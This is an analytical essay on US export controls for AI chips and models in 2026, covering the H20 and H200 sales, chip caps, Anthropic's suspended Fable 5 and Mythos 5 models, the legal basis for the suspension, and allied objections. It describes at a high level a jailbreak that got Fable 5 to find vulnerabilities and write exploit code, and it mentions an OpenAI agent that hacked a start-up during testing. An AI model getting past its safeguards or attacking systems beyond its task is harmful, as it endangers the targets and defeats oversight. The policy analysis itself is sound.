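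The permitted chip has to be well below the seller's best, or the sale gives away the lead. It also has to beat the buyer's own best in some respect, or there is little reason to buy it and no dependence can form. Call the performance of the seller's best chip S, that of the buyer's best chip B, and that of the permitted chip P. Then

B < P ≤ S ÷ k

where k is how many times better the seller wants its own best chip to be. When S rises, the seller can afford to permit a better chip. When B rises, the seller has to permit one or lose its customers. If B rises faster than S for long enough, no chip satisfies both conditions and the policy has run its course.

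The TPP figures in the table are based on the manufacturer's published speed for each chip, without sparsity. NVIDIA's best chip changed during 2026, so the table includes both the B300, from the Blackwell generation, and its successor, Rubin.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second × bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
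| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 × 16 | 12,800 | 3.2 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 8.0 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | 22.0 |

When BIS made H200 exports possible in January 2026, NVIDIA's best chip, the B300, was 3.8 times as powerful as the H200. Rubin is 8.8 times as powerful. If k is 4, the move from the B300 to Rubin raises the ceiling from a TPP of 15,000 to 35,000, so the same principle now permits a chip more than twice as powerful as the H200. TPP somewhat overstates the B300's power because the chip's score comes from 4-bit arithmetic. In the 8-bit arithmetic that many developers use for training, the B300 reaches about 40,000. Huawei's best chip has improved less. Its newer Ascend 950 has a TPP of only about 8,000, although one version has faster memory than the 910C.

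Trump has not kept a fixed gap between the best chips and those he lets China buy. NVIDIA began shipping the H200 in 2024, and he agreed to its sale to China in December 2025. NVIDIA began shipping Blackwell chips in late 2024, so if China had to wait two or three years from November 2026 to buy them, they would be about four or five years old. The wait would end between November 2028 and November 2029, and most of that window falls after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

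A constant ratio protects only a relative lead. Like outright denial, it can delay China's access to a particular AI ability, such as helping with a biological weapon, but cannot prevent that access for good.

### The H20, banned and released

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its thresholds in October 2023. Its TPP of 2,368 was about half the main threshold and less than a fifth of the Ascend 910C's. But NVIDIA kept the H20's memory fast, which matters for running models because a chip has to read the weights it is using from memory to produce each word or part of a word. If those weights take up 50 gigabytes, the H20 can read them 80 times a second and the H200 96 times. For a single user, then, the H200 is only a fifth faster, although its TPP is nearly seven times as high.

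In April 2025 the administration told NVIDIA it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, and applied the requirement to other chips with the same memory or link speed. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock it could not sell elsewhere and for purchase commitments. In July, after Huang had met Trump, the administration promised to grant the licences. Lutnick tied the change to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, and said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them hooked on American technology, while keeping back the best chips. Sacks argued that selling the H20 would deprive Huawei of a large market it could use to grow. In August NVIDIA and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.

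Chinese buyers did not come back. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security flaws in the H20, officials discouraged companies from ordering it, and NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. That month Huang said NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In December Trump offered the H200 instead.

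### The conditions of January 2026

BIS wrote the H200 decision into its regulations on 15 January 2026. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 reaches about three quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS named, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. A half-size version of the B300, which NVIDIA reportedly considered for China, would have a TPP of 30,000 and would not qualify. The limits are fixed, so BIS would have to amend them whenever it wanted to change how advanced a chip China could buy.

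BIS also limited quantity. China and Macau together may receive at most half as much of a chip as customers in the United States have received for use there. BIS measures this in units in the preamble and in total TPP in the regulation, but the two are equivalent for a single model of chip. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application, so the cap is higher for a chip that has sold well there for years than for a new one. A chip that NVIDIA made only for China would have a cap of zero. Applicants must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers.

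Before each shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample there and confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale. These tests can catch mislabelled chips, but they can't show how the buyer will use the chips.

BIS relies on customer checks for that. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must also list the intended remote users in China and seven other places, and the buyer needs permission from BIS to pass on models trained on the chips to any undisclosed party. Most of this information comes from the Chinese customer. BIS promises to confirm the relevant parts routinely,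 by whatever methods it finds appropriate. The company's own screening procedures will not much reassure someone who believes, as Chhabra does, that the Chinese military can use whatever a large Chinese company has.

The relaxation applies only inside China and Macau. Kenari, the hypothetical data centre in Johor, would still face a presumption of denial for the H200, while its parent in Shenzhen could apply for the same chip under the relaxed policy.

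The rule does not mention any payment to the government. Instead, the United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they entered the country on their way to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explained. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the testing requirement brings the chips to the United States. An import tariff is easier to defend in court than a charge on exports, because the US Constitution forbids taxing exports.

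The payment gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it restricts for security. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected more broadly that Trump had turned export controls into a "bargaining chip", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Officials had also held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List while they tried to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Kessler defended the H200 policy by saying that controls should change as technology does and that the sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

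### Few chips arrive

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) noted that this included Hong Kong.

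The Chinese government was the main obstacle, as NVIDIA told American regulators in an August filing. In July Chinese officials had reportedly told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all, but should prefer Chinese processors for running models, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. ByteDance and Tencent then took the first deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them.

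NVIDIA reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, a figure that covers all Hopper chips, not only the H200. In November two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and one said that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with a stockpile that large. If those sales included the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000, yet an eight-chip server was on offer in mainland China for about $900,000. Perhaps NVIDIA had not yet booked most of the chips as sales, or the stockpile was smaller than the sources believed.

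On 17 November Kress announced, without giving a reason, that NVIDIA had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. NVIDIA could still sell the H200 and H20 to vetted Chinese buyers, but not Blackwell or Rubin, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. In Congress, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren had brought their AI Overwatch Act, which would block Blackwell sales to China, into the final negotiations over the annual defence bill. If the act passes, a president will no longer be able to decide alone when Blackwell is old enough to sell to China.

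### Will the buyers become dependent?

Beijing's refusals are the best evidence against the dependence argument, which assumes that Chinese companies choose their own chips. The Chinese government can choose for them, and it wants its own chip industry. Sacks acknowledged in December 2025 that Beijing was turning down the H200 for this reason. The refusals gave Huawei the protected market that the administration had hoped to deny it.

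Washington's behaviour in 2025 made Beijing's caution look sensible. Chinese buyers lost a supplier in April and got it back in July, which gave them good reason to pay for an alternative. Their dependence is also useful to the United States mainly because Washington can threaten to cut off supplies, and buyers who see that threat will try not to depend on American suppliers. Washington could promise never to cut them off again, but it would then give up its leverage, and few in Beijing would believe the promise.

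Defenders can answer that Chinese companies still want NVIDIA's chips. The price of an H200 server in China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026. Singh writes in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that most large technology companies there still train their models with CUDA, although DeepSeek plans to train its next one mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. Beijing's compromise of using American chips for training and Chinese ones for running models would keep developers on CUDA for the work that is probably hardest to move. On this view, even modest sales slow the switch to Chinese chips. But China was already pursuing its own chips when NVIDIA had, by Huang's account, 95 per cent of the Chinese market.

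It is also unclear whether NVIDIA's sales take any business from Huawei. The high prices of 2026 suggest a shortage, and in a shortage Chinese companies buy every chip they can get from both suppliers. The H200 then adds to China's computing power without replacing a Huawei chip. The argument for selling is stronger if Huawei could make enough chips to fill the orders NVIDIA gives up.

### One chip or half a million

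Critics also object that the step-behind principle is based on the performance of each chip, when total computing power matters more. Developers train large models on many thousands of chips at once and can compensate for weaker ones by using more. If there really were 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they had a combined TPP of 9.5 billion, equal to that of 158,000 B300s or 68,000 Rubins. It is harder to keep that many chips working together. At 700 watts each, they would also draw 420 megawatts, nearly twice as much as the equivalent B300s, but a country with plenty of electricity could supply that.

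BIS addresses this with the 50 per cent cap, which limits China to at most a third of the two countries' combined shipments of a given chip. American companies also buy Blackwell and Rubin chips, which China is not allowed to buy, so the United States should stay much further ahead in total computing power than the cap alone suggests. That meets Huang's condition that America should have more chips as well as better ones.

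The cap does not limit sales of weaker products that China can buy without meeting the H200's conditions. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful model that complies with the export rules. At list prices the order was worth more than $35 billion, over 14 times the licensed Hopper sales that NVIDIA reported for the quarter.

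## The case for restricting by danger, whoever the user is

Another view bases restrictions on what a model can do, whereas supporters of denial and supporters of sales both ask what the United States should let China buy. If a model can break into a hospital's network, everyone who wants to use that ability would face the same safeguards and vetting, whether they live in Ohio, Estonia or Sichuan. Nationality would count at most as a secondary sign of risk, weighed alongside a user's employer, record and purpose.

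Restricting by danger suits models better than chips, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can treat every user and every request differently. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), partly takes this approach. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14. The scheme is voluntary, and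 the order sets no nationality test for the partners.

### Equal safeguards, unequal trust

The best argument for this view is that misuse also happens at home. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards works for anyone who types it. The executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, without distinguishing foreigners from Americans. A rule that blocks only foreigners leaves American criminals with access to the model, and a foreign spy can get round it with a stolen American account.

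Foreigners also defend software that Americans use. Banks in Frankfurt and Chicago run many of the same programs, so a flaw that a European finds and reports can be fixed for both. Project Glasswing, which gives vetted defenders early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, relies on this. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the project had roughly 200 member organisations and that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls such models a real change for defenders, but only if defenders have reliable access to them.

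Giving everyone the same safeguards means blocking some harmless requests. Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that stop a model from answering when a request looks harmful. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of attacks but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of other requests. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 attacks and about 100,000 harmless requests, many of them from people repairing software.

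Vetting users is one way round this. Known defenders get a version with fewer safeguards, and everyone else gets the strict one. This still divides users into two classes, as country-based restrictions do, but people qualify for the less restricted version by showing who they work for and what they will do with it, rather than by nationality.

### When the user is a state

Defenders of asymmetric controls reply that some dangers depend on which state is behind the user. Police can arrest a criminal, but a military intelligence service has a large staff, works through front companies and has its government's protection. Safeguards also filter requests one at a time, and an army benefits from many requests that no filter should block, such as planning supply routes or fixing software. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, since it already refuses service to China and to companies under majority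 Chinese ownership.

A danger-based rule can address some of this by requiring applicants to state their affiliations. Country would still be useful evidence. If one applicant in 1,000 from a hostile state worked for its military intelligence service, compared with one in 100,000 from elsewhere, applicants from that state would be 100 times as likely to work for the service, which would justify checking them more closely. But a flat ban would turn away 999 harmless people for every officer, and a trained officer would probably apply with another country's papers.

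The reply is strongest when a hostile military uses AI for ordinary tasks, because nothing in the request indicates danger and only the user's identity matters. It supports restrictions on particular states and the organisations that serve them, but the US government went much further in June 2026.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

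On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, addressed to it alone, from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. He required a licence before the company exported, reexported or transferred either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quoted the key sentence. Because the EAR do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, a Chinese citizen with a US green card could use Fable 5 without a licence, but a British officer at NATO and Anthropic's own foreign employees could not.

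Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone that evening. The order treated Americans and foreigners differently on paper, but in practice it shut out both. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed open, and Constantin reported that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version that the closure did not cover.

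At the start of June, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body in Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) listed ENISA and NATO among the organisations that lost access without notice. It is unclear whether ENISA had begun using Mythos by then or lost only the offer of access. Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one.

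On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, dropping the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he had judged the safeguards against "diversion risks" appropriate but reserved the right to change the list at any time. More than 100 organisations were on it, according to a source in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic described them as American. Access now depended on whether the user's employer was on the list rather than on the user's nationality. A French engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, while an American engineer at an unlisted French bank still had to wait.

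Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, while the public model, Fable 5, stayed closed for four more days. That order makes sense if the government was worried mainly about unknown users. On 30 June, the government withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 reopened worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

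### How serious was the bypass?

In his first letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he did not describe the evidence. Anthropic learned that the concern was a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for the assessment work, according to S&P Global (2026).

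Anthropic's own claims about Mythos 5 support the government's case. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, but its safeguards keep the public from using them. Amazon's researchers got past one of those safeguards within days of the release. Officials could not rule out that a foreign intelligence service would find a wider gap, and they could reverse a suspension more easily than a theft of secrets or an attack on a power grid.

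Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and gave nobody a new ability. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to show how one could be exploited. When Anthropic repeated the work, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could produce the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over flaws like this one would halt almost all new releases in the industry.

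If Anthropic's tests are right, the order added almost no security against that particular bypass, because a Chinese officer could have got the same help from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result, and it has said that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The order also covered Mythos 5, where the argument that weaker models can give the same help does not apply, and the case for controlling that model did not depend on Amazon's report.

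Anthropic and the government settled the matter with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. It applies to every user, American or foreign, as the danger-based view recommends. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a similar analysis, which interpreted the order as a safety measure that applied to foreigners mainly because export law was the only tool immediately available.

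That reading explains the haste and the settlement better than it explains the exemptions. If the government had cared only about the jailbreak, it could have cleared ENISA or a British agency for Mythos 5 along with the American organisations.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, none of which depends on the user's nationality. Two measure what an attacker gains: how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools and how many different tasks it unlocks. The other two measure how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease, since it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic has not said what score would justify withdrawing a model, which is the decision the government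 had to make.

### Is an answer to a prompt an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR. It lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

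The order was legally valid only if the models were items covered by the EAR, a foreigner's use of them counted as an export, and the two powers extended to every foreigner in the world. Lawyers have doubted all three conditions.

The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Model weights probably qualify, but Mayer Brown noted that Lutnick did not name any controlled item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer could be technology if it explained how to make something on the control list, but the letter targeted the models, not particular answers.

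The second point is the hardest for the government. A user sends a prompt and gets text back, while the weights and source code stay with the developer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. BIS also wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release of that technology.

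Commerce could answer that a rival can distill a model from enough of its replies. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reverse engineering software distributed as object code, the form a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously recover the source code, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison favours Anthropic, but it is weaker if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering.

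The essay also suggests that the exemption for widely disseminated software might apply to Anthropic. That is hard to combine with the previous argument, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it.

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but Lutnick's requirement also covered Canada and Japan. The government's best defence is the risk of diversion, because someone in Canada can lend an account to someone in Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. BIS normally uses is-informed letters against particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) gives the example of letters to American chip companies about customers in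 China with possible links to weapons programmes.

Lawler's Remote Access Security Act was still before Congress. The bill suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power Lutnick had used, though Congress sometimes passes a law only to remove doubt.

### Who checked the decision?

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817(b)(2) requires for naming an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

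Kessler confirmed in July that no interagency review had taken place. He said none was necessary, because is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which help review licence applications. This is a reasonable answer for section 744.22, but it does not address the members' question about section 4817, which has its own process.

The lack of review matters more because the government and Anthropic were already in dispute. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by naming the company a supply-chain risk. Some observers suspected that it was now punishing Anthropic again. OpenAI's treatment counts somewhat against that suspicion, since on 26 June the company announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of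 vetted partners at the government's request. But the government had threatened Anthropic with prosecution rather than making a request, and without a published standard nobody outside the government can tell whether that difference was fair. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's main complaint, which was that the government has enormous power over these models and no coherent legal framework for using it.

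Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law. It also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which the sanctions law protects. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never decide whether a prompt is an export.

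Anthropic asked for a statute giving the government the power to stop a release, with a fair and transparent process and a technical basis.

### The written rule that nobody had to follow

The Commerce Department had written a general control on AI models 17 months earlier. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would need

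10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10 million seconds,

or nearly four months. Real training runs do not reach full speed and would take longer. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the threshold at the time, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most powerful open-weight model, so the threshold would rise as developers published larger models. If a developer released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would become exempt. BIS had thus included a test of foreign availability, which is whether the restricted side can get an equivalent elsewhere. Lutnick's letter contained no such test, although Anthropic's main defence was that equivalents existed.

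Exports of controlled weights needed a licence for every destination. Applications faced a presumption of denial unless the destination was on a list of friendly ones, which included Japan, Germany and Taiwan (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). Subsidiaries of Chinese companies in those destinations still faced the presumption. The control therefore set a threshold for all models but treated buyers unequally.

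It had three advantages over the June letter: a developer could calculate in advance whether its model would be covered, the same test applied to every company, and BIS invited public comments. But it would not have dealt with the problem of June 2026, because it controlled the movement of weights and not remote use. The number of training operations also does not reflect a model's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and would presumably have received the same classification, even though the difference in their safeguards was what mattered.

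The control never had any practical effect. Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, according to the congressional watchdog GAO, but the Commerce Department dropped it two days earlier. The formal repeal followed in November 2026 (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

### What the government can still do

After the repeal, the government had no published threshold above which a model needs an export licence, but it kept the general powers that Lutnick had used. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. That order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The limit applies only to that section and leaves powers under other laws intact, so Lutnick could demand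 a licence ten days after Trump signed the order.

The November 2026 rule affects models indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also requires a licence when someone uses rented chips to train or supply models for companies from China and the other restricted countries. This requirement applies to hardware exported from the United States or transferred abroad, so it would not cover a model that a developer runs in Virginia.

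The government could be more precise. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and list them under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list, where every developer could read them. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that in July Ted Lieu, one of the four who had written to Lutnick, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing. That danger came from the model's own behaviour, so its users' nationality was irrelevant.

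No second order like the one against Anthropic had become public by early December 2026, but is-informed letters are confidential, so there may have been others. Access remained unequal even after the order against Anthropic was withdrawn. In July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when foreign partners could regain access.

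ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, for defensive work only. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that the agency also had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and an insider told Techzine that Britain's government testing institute had not received it either (*EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). Neither Anthropic nor the US government has said publicly whether danger, nationality or the state of negotiations kept the newer model from them.

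## The objections of the countries under restriction

The restricted governments took no part in writing these rules. China objects that the rules single it out. Malaysia, Singapore, the Gulf states, India and Brazil object that Washington judges them by what others might do with their imports. American allies in Europe and elsewhere usually get access but complain that they cannot count on keeping it.

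### China's complaint

In December 2022, two months after the first chip controls, China challenged them at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but the complaint stalled at the consultation stage. China cited the duty to treat all trading partners alike and the general ban on restricting exports. On their face, the controls break both rules. The United States relies on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a member do what "it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, such as trade in goods meant for a military. Washington argues that each member decides for itself whether this exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. But the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government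 that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case undecided.

The political objection is about development. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercion that keep other countries from developing AI. In July 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the United Nations on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A year later China's premier proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. These efforts let China present its grievance as one that most of the world shares, though they don't oblige anyone to sell chips.

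The complaint is strongest against controls meant to preserve a general lead. An American official could defend a control on weapons research to a Chinese citizen as a limit on his government. The official would find it much harder to defend a policy of keeping "as large of a lead as possible", because slower growth in China is then part of the aim.

China's own conduct weakens its objection to controls that discriminate between countries. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, to the United States alone. Beijing calls such steps countermeasures, but a government that uses country-based bans cannot easily maintain that they are wrong in principle. Washington's most frequently cited worry is that chips sold to civilian buyers will reach the Chinese military, and China's governance proposals include no inspections to check whether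 this happens.

### Countries judged by their customers

Trade statistics can make a country like Singapore look guilty. NVIDIA recorded 22 per cent of its worldwide chip revenue there, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says most of the chips never enter Singapore, because companies book the sale there and ship them straight to another country. He is more worried about the chips that local companies and data centres use. His government says it knows exactly where those are, and it has offered to help American officials check.

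The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, weakens his assurance. Singapore helped American officials inspect the company in June 2025, but Megaspeed still faces allegations that it diverted NVIDIA chips to China. It says its business was lawful. Inspectors can confirm that servers are in the right building on the day they visit, but not that the servers will stay there.

The November 2026 licence rule for five countries also burdens companies that are not under suspicion. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the rule affects anyone who wants to own chips, including telecoms companies, research institutes and government AI projects. Companies that rent from an American cloud provider are less affected, because American-owned data centres are exempt. Hendrichs also expected projects with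 Chinese links to be delayed by months, and said that lenders hold back when a borrower cannot say when the chips will arrive.

Washington can defend the exemption for American companies by pointing out that they answer to American courts and must report their shipments. But from a Malaysian telecoms company's point of view, the rule against diversion also drives its customers to American competitors. If diversion were the only concern, a Malaysian operator that accepted the same reporting duties and American inspections would have a good claim to the same exemption.

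None of the Southeast Asian governments has openly defied the rule. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, told its operators to comply. Singapore's ministries said they were looking for ways to give the country's companies "trusted access", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Both countries need American chips, so their compliance is weak evidence that they find the rule fair.

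Southeast Asian countries also need China. Okun and Viterale write in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that governments in the region have asked the United States and China for more than a decade not to make them choose sides. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies carrying out American restrictions on Huawei's chips might be violating Chinese sanctions law. If Beijing treats the November rule the same way, a Malaysian data centre could break Chinese law by dropping its Chinese customers, or lose its supply of chips by keeping them without a licence.

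### Allies and the fear of withdrawal

Allies have a different problem, because they can lose access without having done anything to cause it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models did this to NATO, ENISA and Britain, and an alliance treaty gave them no right to be notified.

An official in Washington could fairly reply that the interruption was short and that spies work in allied countries too. But a hospital network or a bank cannot build its defences on a model that may be withdrawn on a Friday evening, even if it returns 18 days later. A Chinese open-weight model may be less capable, but nobody can withdraw a copy that the bank has already downloaded. Each sudden withdrawal therefore gives allies more reason to use the alternatives that Washington wants them to avoid.

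### The ranked world of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Biden administration a week before it left office, was the fullest attempt to give every country a place in the export controls. In the rule's preamble, published in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and help governments carry out mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits for health and education if trustworthy organisations ran the models under secure conditions. The rule was meant to spread these benefits while keeping the largest clusters of chips in trusted hands.

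BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sorted countries into three groups. The middle group had about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025).

| Group | Members | Large orders of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Australia, Britain, France and Germany | No individual licence for companies located and headquartered in the group |
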